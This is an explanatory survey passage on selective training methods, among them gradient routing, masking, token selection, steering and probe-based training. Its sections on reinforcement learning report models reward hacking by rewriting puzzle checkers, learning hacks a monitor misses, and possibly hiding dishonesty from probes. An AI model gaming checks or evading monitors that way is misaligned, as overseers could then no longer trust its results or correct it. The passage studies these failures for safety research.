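In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted these neurons, trained the model on general web text for 32 steps, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two relevant texts. The table shows how far the loss rose above its starting level.

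| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| The same, leaving out the 20 tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the reserved neurons, without the repair, harmed the model's performance on general text more than on virology, so those neurons had also been helping with general text. Only after the repair was virology harmed more, as intended. Leaving out the 20 tokens hardly changed the result, which shows that the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

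Their last experiment used reinforcement learning on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent could finish on a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to choose diamonds, but the reward system could identify only some of the squares, and the agent could tell which ones. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts the system could identify and to head for nearby ones it couldn't.

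For gradient routing, the agent had two experts. Episodes that ended on an identified diamond updated only one expert, and those that ended on an identified ghost updated only the other. After training, the agent used the diamond expert alone. With 5% of squares identifiable, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

### Why unlabelled examples can end up in the right region

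Filtering can't remove an unwanted text that has no label, so the model trains on it like any other. Gradient routing seems to handle such texts better. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which the model also comes to use the assigned region for unlabelled examples of the same kind.

Suppose labelled biology examples have raised both of B's weights in the five-weight network to 1.38. B now contributes about 1.9, and the output is 2.9. For an unlabelled biology example with a target of 3, the error signal is only −0.1, so A's weights change a tenth as much as they would have at the start. B's gradients are also 1.38 times A's because B's weights are larger. The general region learns less for both reasons, and it would learn nothing if B had corrected the whole error.

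This works only if the unlabelled example passes through B. One method in the forest experiment sent labelled forest stories through one set of neurons and all other stories through a second set, so unlabelled forest stories trained only the second set. Deleting the first set removed the topic from the network only when every forest story had a label.

Some evidence suggests that absorption also reaches related subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. In most layers, they let gradients from the token "California" pass through only one entry of the activations. After training, that entry was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

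Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a region reserved for Spanish. They ran new texts through the model without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the Spanish region than elsewhere. But the general region's gradients were of similar size for both languages, which fits the theory less well. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of those gradients may matter more than their size.

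### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking. It masks weights instead of activations, applies the masks in every layer, and trains the rest of the network to work without the removable region. The table shows the effect of each kind of example when the region is for biology.

| Example | Forward pass | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
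| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Biology region |
| Labelled as general | Without the biology region | All others |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The region is small, with one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the feed-forward neurons.

They first trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its ability in Spanish. Whenever some Spanish stories were unlabelled, the method removed more of that ability than filtering or the original form of gradient routing did. The resulting model was worse at English than one trained on filtered data. With 1% of the Spanish data unlabelled, its loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

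They measured how much Spanish leaked into the general weights by estimating how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to match the model after deletion. In one run, 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked. Filtering would have left all the unlabeled Spanish in the training data, which counts as 100% leakage by this measure. The leaked share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, the missing labels were random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, which the region might absorb less well.

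The second application was closer to actual use. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and aimed to remove its knowledge of biology. Biology articles, as labeled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier, made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environment articles.

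Each result is a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation than its full training run. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

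Selective Gradient Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the related sciences. It was the only method that made general knowledge worse. Elsewhere in the paper, this penalty is 6%. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because they used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects and so trained on more general text.

Original gradient routing trained far less efficiently. Its losses at the end of training were similar to those the weakly filtered model reached after only 20% of training. Masking the weights' gradients therefore removed most of the method's inefficiency in this experiment.

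Shilov and colleagues also tested how fast each model relearned biology when fine-tuned on equal amounts of biology and other text. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method that takes a finished model and scrambles its internal representations of the unwanted text. The RMU model returned to the ordinary model's level after 50 steps. The models trained with Selective Gradient Masking and the strict filter each took 350 steps, and the one trained with the weak filter took 325.

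The model may have relearned more slowly simply because it was weaker, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that had stopped training early and were equally good at general knowledge. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, although its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the knowledge may therefore have been easy to recover, but most was about as hard to recover as if the model had never read the biology articles.

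### Larger models

All of these language models are small by 2026 standards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every feed-forward layer. Text on that subject always trains the subject's module and sometimes also trains the general weights (half of the time in the main experiment). General text occasionally runs with a random module switched on, so that the model works with or without it.

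In the main experiment, an 800-million-weight model trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With the right modules switched on or off, its performance came close to that of five models trained with different subjects filtered out of their data, and it took a fifth of their total training compute. As models grew, GRAM continued to match filtering, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened. That gap is measured against an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that larger models still predict the removed subjects better than smaller ones do.

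Training a model on filtered text and then adding each sensitive subject with LoRA did as well as GRAM in the main tests. But several GRAM modules worked together without loss, while combining several LoRA updates worsened performance on every subject. GRAM also removed more sensitive knowledge than either LoRA or filtering when half the data had no labels, which again supports absorption.

Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. They also tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, so a more determined attacker might recover more. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

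These methods start from random weights, but most developers already have a trained model with its knowledge spread throughout. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge into a removable region of such a model. Their method, REX, adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model. These start as copies of the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. Hazardous text then trains only the new experts, while general text trains only the old ones. Without further training on hazardous text, the old experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge through catastrophic forgetting.

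On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on the general test MMLU by less than 3 points. This result can't be attributed to masking alone, because REX also weakens the copied experts at the start and applies a light form of RMU at the end to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

Fine-tuning on 250 million ordinary tokens raised the REX model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8%. It raised the best competing method's accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in REX, the developers put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and take them out again afterwards, so these experts can absorb some of the knowledge that would otherwise return. Someone who fine-tunes the published model doesn't have those experts, so the knowledge might come back faster.

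### Confining bad habits in reinforcement learning

Gradient routing could also help with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can penalise the hacks that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. One of the researchers described the alternative in a talk also titled *Gradient Routing*: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

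Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to an existing model and freeze everything else. They train only the removable set on answers that the monitor flags, and both sets on all other answers. Flagging an answer doesn't change its reward, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the reward. They double the removable set's gradient for flagged answers to keep the total amount of learning roughly constant. Adam's rescaling would largely cancel this doubling, so they base the rescaling on the gradient before masking.

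The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned both its solution and the program that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the checker with one that always passed or by removing the rule that each number may be used only once. The monitor detected only the first method. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the checker but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, it replaced the checker in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, the overall rate of cheating was 1.6%, below the 4.7% at the start of reinforcement learning. When it could not cheat, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before.

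Absorption may have had little to do with this success. The model was already earning its reward from the detectable hack, so undetectable hacks hardly appeared in training. In some smaller experiments they did appear and the method still worked, so their rarity can't explain the success there. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, they didn't find the strong separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

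The largest test used supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on programming tasks. Half of the example solutions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those had labels. When the researchers told the finished model to cheat, it never did, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that instruction, most methods cheated at similarly low rates. The researchers trained only one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

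The method also failed in some cases. In one version of a sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every attempt, so training had no honest answers to reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better in that version. In two of six small test environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero when the researchers skipped the part of training that runs without the removable neurons.

### What developers have to decide in advance

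Confinement spares developers from having to interpret a trained network, but they must decide before training which knowledge to separate, how much of the network to give it and which examples to label as belonging to it. They can't use the method to correct an unexpected mistake in a finished model unless they add a new region and train again. The masks remain in force throughout training, so the map doesn't go out of date as Chen and colleagues' circuit maps did, but later training without masks could still put the same knowledge elsewhere.

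Researchers can also use confinement to test localisation, because they know which weights should hold the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a testbed that uses masks to place invented personal data in chosen weights of existing OLMo language models. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method targets those weights. The masks select individual weights instead of whole components. To save memory, the testbed stores up to 32 masks in one number per weight, using one bit for each mask.

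### Abilities that need both regions

Many abilities draw on more than one region of the network. A question about antibiotics may need both chemistry from the general region and biology from the removable region. Under Selective Gradient Masking, what each region learns from such a question depends on the question's label. If the label is biology, the removable region can build on the general region's chemistry, and deleting the removable region removes the ability but leaves the chemistry. If the label is general, the removable region is off, so the other weights have to learn any biology they need, and this knowledge remains after deletion. If there is no label, both regions may learn some of the biology.

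Useful skills can also end up in the removable neurons. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest answers train these neurons too, so deleting them can remove part of what the model learned about the task. On four variants of two programming tests, where training hardly increased the model's cheating, deleting the neurons lowered its performance by 3 to 7 points.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. The weak Wikipedia filter kept all the articles on related sciences but still had a 7% penalty on those subjects, because knowing biology helps with medicine. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, but hope that choosing a narrower region will reduce the damage.

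Strict confinement also makes the separated subject harder to learn. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it would have been a poor choice even for users permitted to use that knowledge. The model could use its general weights to process biology texts, but training on those texts could not improve them, and the biology region had only 64 neurons per layer. Shilov and colleagues then increased this to 256 and let biology texts change the embeddings and the outgoing weights of the feed-forward layers. This reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%, meaning more biology remained in the model.

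## Can the training signal itself be made more selective?

Gradient routing restricts which weights an example can change. Developers can also let an example change any weight but restrict what it teaches. Each token in a training text adds its own term to the loss, so dropping that term removes its contribution to the update. Researchers have tried limiting the training signal to certain tokens, steps of an argument, or features in the activations. This changes the direction of the update, but in models with smooth activation functions the update still changes most of the weights.

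### One score for ten tokens

Suppose a box holds 6 rows of 4 eggs, 5 eggs break, and a model has to work out how many are left. It answers "6 × 4 = 26, minus 5 = 21". This answer has ten tokens, counting the comma. Only the fifth, "26", is wrong, since 26 minus 5 is 21.

GRPO samples several answers to each question and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and two of four answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether it is a "pivotal deduction or a stylistic filler" (*Self-Distilled RLVR*, 2026).

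The tokens still don't get equal gradients. If the model gave a token probability p, an advantage of −1 pushes that token's score down in proportion to 1 − p, so the update barely lowers the scores of tokens the model was sure of. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three ways of penalising the egg answer. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it chose a token. It is 0 if only one token was possible and about 0.69 if two were equally likely.

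| Token | Probability | Entropy | Push, whole answer penalised | Push, two highest-entropy tokens only | Push, wrong step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| minus | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
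| 5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With one score for the whole answer, the error gets 30% of the total push. The other 70% discourages tokens that did no harm, such as an opening "6" instead of "4". Most of this is noise that averages out over many answers, because correct answers also start with "6", and there the same token gets an advantage of +1. With a more selective signal, the model could learn the same thing from fewer answers, as long as the signal keeps the right tokens.

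The problem is worse when an answer gets several scores at once. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that the penalty for one error is spread over the whole response, where credit from the other scores can outweigh it. Its method compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the information relevant to one score, then applies that score mainly to the tokens whose predictions change. If a database query fails because it selects the wrong column, most of the penalty goes to the column's name.

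### Choosing tokens in pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, every token of a web page counts equally. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on individual tokens while training a small language model further on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. It was already low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

To find the tokens worth learning, they first trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. They then scored each token by its excess loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's. If the losses on a step in a proof are 3.0 for the current model and 1.0 for the reference model, the excess is 2.0, and the token seems learnable. On a random serial number, the losses might be 8.0 and 7.9, so there is little to gain from training on it. The model still reads the whole text, but only the 60% or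 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss contribute to the training loss.

After training on 15 billion tokens of text, a model with 1.1 billion weights averaged 38.1 on nine tests with selection and 21.6 without it. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 66.2 with selection and 55.8 without it. But the reference model had learned from 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematics that the ordinary training did not include. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web pages and scored tokens by its loss or uncertainty, selection improved scores by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. So much of the larger gain probably came from the extra data that guided the selection.

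### Training on the most uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied token selection to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They first measured the entropy of over a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning could take a new direction, while the most certain ones completed words or formulas.

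They then trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but kept only the gradients from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training the smallest model on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The largest model trained only on mathematics, but it also did better on a programming test with selection than without it, so in this case the narrower signal did not reduce transfer. The evidence from other model families is thin. Selection also helped a Llama model, but the model's scores were so low that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

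In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment three times with a smaller model and added random selection as a control. (This group is not the one behind REX.) On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the model averaged 20.0% when trained on all tokens, 21.4% on the top 20% by entropy, and 16.4% on a random 20%. Selecting by entropy clearly beat random selection but only slightly beat using every token, and the scores of individual runs overlapped.

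The advantage disappeared when the problems included images. The averages were 56.5 with all tokens, 56.2 with the top 20%, and 56.0 with a random 20%. A clear image can make the model more certain, so a token that depends on the image may have low entropy. When Jin and colleagues added noise to the images, the entropy rule found only 59% of the tokens whose predictions changed most. Training on tokens chosen by a score that combined entropy with sensitivity to the image beat training on all tokens by 1.7 points.

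### Uncertain tokens and decisive ones

In the egg answer, the two most uncertain tokens are "6" and "minus", so the entropy rule would skip the mistake. High entropy means the model could easily have written something else, but the alternatives may all have worked equally well.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, define a token's forking value as the variance in the chance of a correct final answer across the possible next tokens. Suppose the model writes "24" at the fifth position with probability 0.65, and it finishes correctly 95% of the time after "24" but 5% of the time after any other token. The forking value is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.9², or about 0.18. If every way of starting the answer succeeds equally often, the first token has a forking value of zero, even though its entropy is nearly twice that of the fifth token.

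The forking value is the product of two quantities. One is the chance that two independent draws of the next token would differ, which the model's probabilities give directly. The other is how much the difference matters, and measuring that requires finishing the answer many times from each alternative. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhao and colleagues found that the second quantity was roughly constant over most tokens, but about six times as high in the most uncertain 0.25%. They therefore rank the tokens of each answer by entropy and reduce their influence gradually:

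weight = 2^(−q/λ)

Here q is the token's rank as a fraction of the answer's length, and λ is 0.10 for correct answers and 0.14 for wrong ones. In a correct answer, a token a tenth of the way down the ranking gets half the weight of the most uncertain token, and no weight falls below 0.1.

They also tested Wang and colleagues' rule, which ranks tokens across the whole batch, so a long, hesitant wrong answer can keep most of its tokens while a confident correct one loses all of them. The table shows accuracy in percent, mostly from single runs.

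| Tokens that count | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally (DAPO) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20% of the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each answer | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter, random ranking | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter, reversed ranking | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |

Selecting from the batch was worse than using all tokens, which contradicts the earlier result. But when Zhao and colleagues ran Wang and colleagues' training script, the same rule beat DAPO by about six points on both AIME tests, so its success seems to depend on other training settings. CreditFilter's advantage over DAPO held up over three repetitions, with average gains of 7.7, 10.5 and 9.1 points. It also produced longer answers, so at the same number of steps it trained on about twice as many tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that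 it still beat DAPO when both had trained on the same number of tokens. All of these results come from one base model.

In short training runs from three checkpoints, CreditFilter's selective weighting moved the model's weights no further than equal weighting did, but it changed the model's predictions more. The KL divergence between the old and new models was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as with equal weighting.

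Tokens that look unimportant can still be useful for training. When only the top 20% of tokens in each answer counted toward training, 25.5% of attempts on AIME 2024 reached the length limit without an answer, compared with 4.6% for DAPO. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the tokens that state the result and end the answer usually have low entropy, so the rule stops reinforcing them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also warns that training on selected tokens can fail because response length collapses or reasoning becomes unstable.

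Researchers don't agree on which tokens matter. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly formatting and terms such as "sqrt", while words that signal a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait", were among the least probable. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) cautions that too much emphasis on improbable tokens can destabilise training. *GMTS* (2026) instead selects tokens by the size of their gradient.

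### Scoring each step

Process supervision judges each step of an answer separately. In the egg example, the first step is wrong and the second is right, so the penalty falls only on the first six tokens, and the error's share of the push rises from 30% to 42%. This method doesn't require guessing from the model's uncertainty, but someone or something has to judge each step.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps in mathematical solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. It was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained only on final answers. They used it to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

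Labels like these are hard to obtain because, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes, judging whether a step is valid may require human experts or formal verification. One alternative is to have the model finish the answer several times from each point and measure how often it succeeds. If 64% of attempts succeed from "6 × 4 =" but only 5% succeed after "26" is added, the error is easy to locate. The branching method in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* found decisive tokens in a similar way, and in that paper, choosing better tokens helped more consistently than choosing which weights to update. But making eight attempts from each token of a 1,000-token answer would require 8,000 continuations.

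*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid both drawbacks. It trains a judge to assess every step and then the final answer, but rewards the judge only for assessing the final answer correctly. If checking the steps helps the judge do that, training should also improve its step judgements, even though they aren't rewarded directly.

A process reward model, which is a learned judge of steps, can also be biased or badly calibrated, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. A check of the final answer is hard to fool if the checker is reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the judge rewards steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Noise from a whole-answer score shrinks as the number of answers grows, but a judge's consistent mistakes add up. One can combine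 the two scores, but they may conflict, and someone has to decide how much each counts.

### Removing or supplying a feature

Training on a single token can teach a model several things at once. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code can also make a model malicious in general. Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Helena Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, is designed to prevent this broader change by finding directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept and removing them during training. The formula is the same as for gradient projection, except that the activations replace the gradient and the concept's direction replaces the protected output's slopes.

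In the backward pass, the same operation removes the error signal's component along the unwanted direction, so the update can't reduce the loss by making more use of the concept at that point in the network. After training, the model runs without the removal. Casademunt and colleagues reported far fewer misaligned answers in their tests on emergent misalignment, with little drop in performance on the training task.

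Preventative steering does the opposite and supplies the unwanted feature during training. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 using persona vectors, directions that represent traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each vector is the model's average activations when it shows the trait minus its average activations when it doesn't. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding this vector during fine-tuning lets the model fit the data without shifting in that direction. Developers stop adding the vector after training.

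Suppose the training answers contain useful facts in a hostile tone. The model can produce the tone through a known feature or an unidentified one. Each feature has one weight that starts at zero, and the two weights need to add up to 1. The table shows what the model learns.

| Training | Facts | Tone, known feature | Tone, unidentified feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Known feature removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
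| Known feature supplied at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the known feature leaves the error in tone, which training then corrects through the other feature. Supplying the known feature corrects the error from the start, so neither weight changes. Removal is safer when the model can fit the examples without the unwanted trait, as with insecure code, because no error is then left for another feature to correct. Supplying the feature is risky if the vector also represents part of the intended lesson, because training then puts less pressure on the model to learn that part.

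Both methods require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance and find the right direction for it. If a useful feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the unwanted one, removing the unwanted one also removes a quarter of the useful feature's strength along its own direction. Blocking a broad feature can also prevent helpful transfer. However, neither method needs new training examples.

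### Subtracting two opposite updates

Contrastive weight steering isolates a behaviour by comparing two fine-tuned models. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, the researchers instructed a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and collected its answers to simple questions. They then collected answers in which it showed the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, leaving out the instructions, and subtracted one weight change from the other:

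direction = (change from showing the trait) − (change from showing its opposite)

Suppose training on answers that show a trait changes three weights by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training on answers that show the opposite trait changes them by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The difference between the two updates is 0, 0.4 and 0. Changes common to both, such as those from learning the answers' format, cancel out. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In a real model the difference usually includes a great many weights, so this method also makes a dense update, even though it is selective about what the model learns.

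On questions unlike the training ones, weight steering changed sycophancy more effectively than adding a persona vector to the activations at run time, especially in what the model said rather than just its tone. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model never to refuse mathematics problems, but it still needed to refuse harmful requests phrased as such problems. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing examples of refusal into the fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that weight steering partially reduces the unwanted changes from fine-tuning while preserving gains on the intended task.

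The researchers compared their method with only one kind of activation steering and did not test preventative steering. They checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice questions. In one reader's informal test on a small model, weight steering did better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight activation steering methods.

The same direction can help monitor training. An update with a high cosine similarity to an "evil" direction may be a sign of emergent misalignment, even if nobody has seen the model misbehave. This worked in most of the reported tests, but we can't tell from a single number what the model has learned.

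### Training against a measurement

The loss can also include an interpretability measurement. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is dishonest, from a model's activations. If training penalises activations that the probe classifies as dishonest, the model might become more honest, or it might keep giving dishonest answers and change its activations so that the probe no longer detects them. Both changes lower the loss, so the penalty does not favour honesty over evading the probe.

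The second outcome leaves developers worse off than before, because they also lose a way of noticing the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability measurements "the most forbidden technique" in 2025 and argued against ever using it. Neel Nanda replied in 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to use a model's internals in training.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers used probes as the only training signal for making models less harmful or more honest. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers kept retraining the probe on the current model's activations, harmful compliance fell substantially. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to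 between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little effect on general ability.

They then trained new probes on the finished models to see whether the properties were still detectable. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad example above a random good one. For harmfulness, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

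A working probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it does not show whether the model uses that information in its decisions. A harmless model may still represent harmfulness in order to recognise it, so the high AUROC is useful for monitoring but doesn't prove that the behaviour has changed. That evidence has to come from the model's answers, and here the results were mixed. The models trained to be harmless refused outright in at most 1% of cases. They often gave garbled text instead, or treated a harmful request as harmless, because the probe penalised bad answers without specifying what a good one was. The models trained for honesty gave coherent answers.

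An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), also found that the result depends on the training method. The original probes stayed useful after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but lost some accuracy when researchers added a probe penalty to supervised fine-tuning on toxic text. The penalty also reduced toxicity no more than simpler methods did. Probes retrained after either kind of training recovered high accuracy.

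These results suggest several safeguards. Developers can retrain the probe as the model changes, penalise drift from the original model's answers on ordinary requests, and keep other measurements out of training as independent checks. They also need to test behaviour directly, including in situations unlike the training data. These safeguards don't cover behaviour that nobody can label, because retraining a probe requires correctly labelled examples. The probe experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work under stronger optimisation.

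## Can a language model write the update itself?

Every method described so far uses gradients at some stage, even if only to rank weights or to find a target. In weight-space programming, a language model works out the change itself. It inspects another network's weights, writes code that edits them, and runs the network to see whether the edit helped. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT introduced the idea on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, and other researchers published a series of follow-up preprints the same month. None of this work has been peer-reviewed.

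### How an editing session works

The editing model, or editor, works in a Python session with access to the other network. It can print weights, compute statistics, run the network on practice questions and overwrite any weight it is permitted to change. It is not allowed to compute gradients or run a training loop. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the editor in the main MIT experiment was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could use practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks and run at most 50 rounds of forward passes.

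The rules vary between studies. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) keeps the limit of 50 forward requests but doesn't let the editor change the token embeddings or the output layer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes other MIT experiments in which the editor had less access. Astra examined only a small network's weights and named the game the network had learned to play, although the prompt explained what each input channel represented. It could not tell from the weights which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns. It also repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of the network's weights, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch.

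ROME and MEMIT also rewrite weights directly, but they apply a fixed formula. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out that both methods get their target values from gradient descent. Here, the editor chooses both the method and the target.

### Repairing a model that repeats itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 hard math problems, it often got stuck repeating the same passage, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that feed-forward layers 15 and 19 add to the activations, and removed that direction from some of the layers' weights.

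The formula is the same as for gradient projection, but applies to the weights instead of an update. For example, if a column of the matrix that writes a layer's output is (2, 1) and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8), the edited column is (0.8, −0.6). It has no component along the unwanted direction, so it can no longer move the activations in that direction.

Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The table gives the results in percent.

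| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500, answers that hit the length limit | 93 | 33.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions), correct | 21.0 | 62.3 |

The result held up when Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the edited model independently in *Self-WSP*. The model scored 49.5% on MATH-500 and 66.9% on GSM8K.

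Out of every 100 MATH-500 answers, about 60 more now finish and about 40 more are correct, so the improvement could come entirely from answers that no longer loop. Инк, a Russian business magazine, attributes the improvement mainly to the model no longer looping rather than to new mathematical knowledge. The improvement on IFEval fits this explanation, because a model that never finishes its answer fails at any task.

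Takehi and colleagues tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), another Russian report, explains that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. The MIT researchers concluded that weight-space programming can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily create an ability it lacks. This is plausible, but a single failure on a very small model is weak evidence for a general rule.

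### Sixteen examples and four editors

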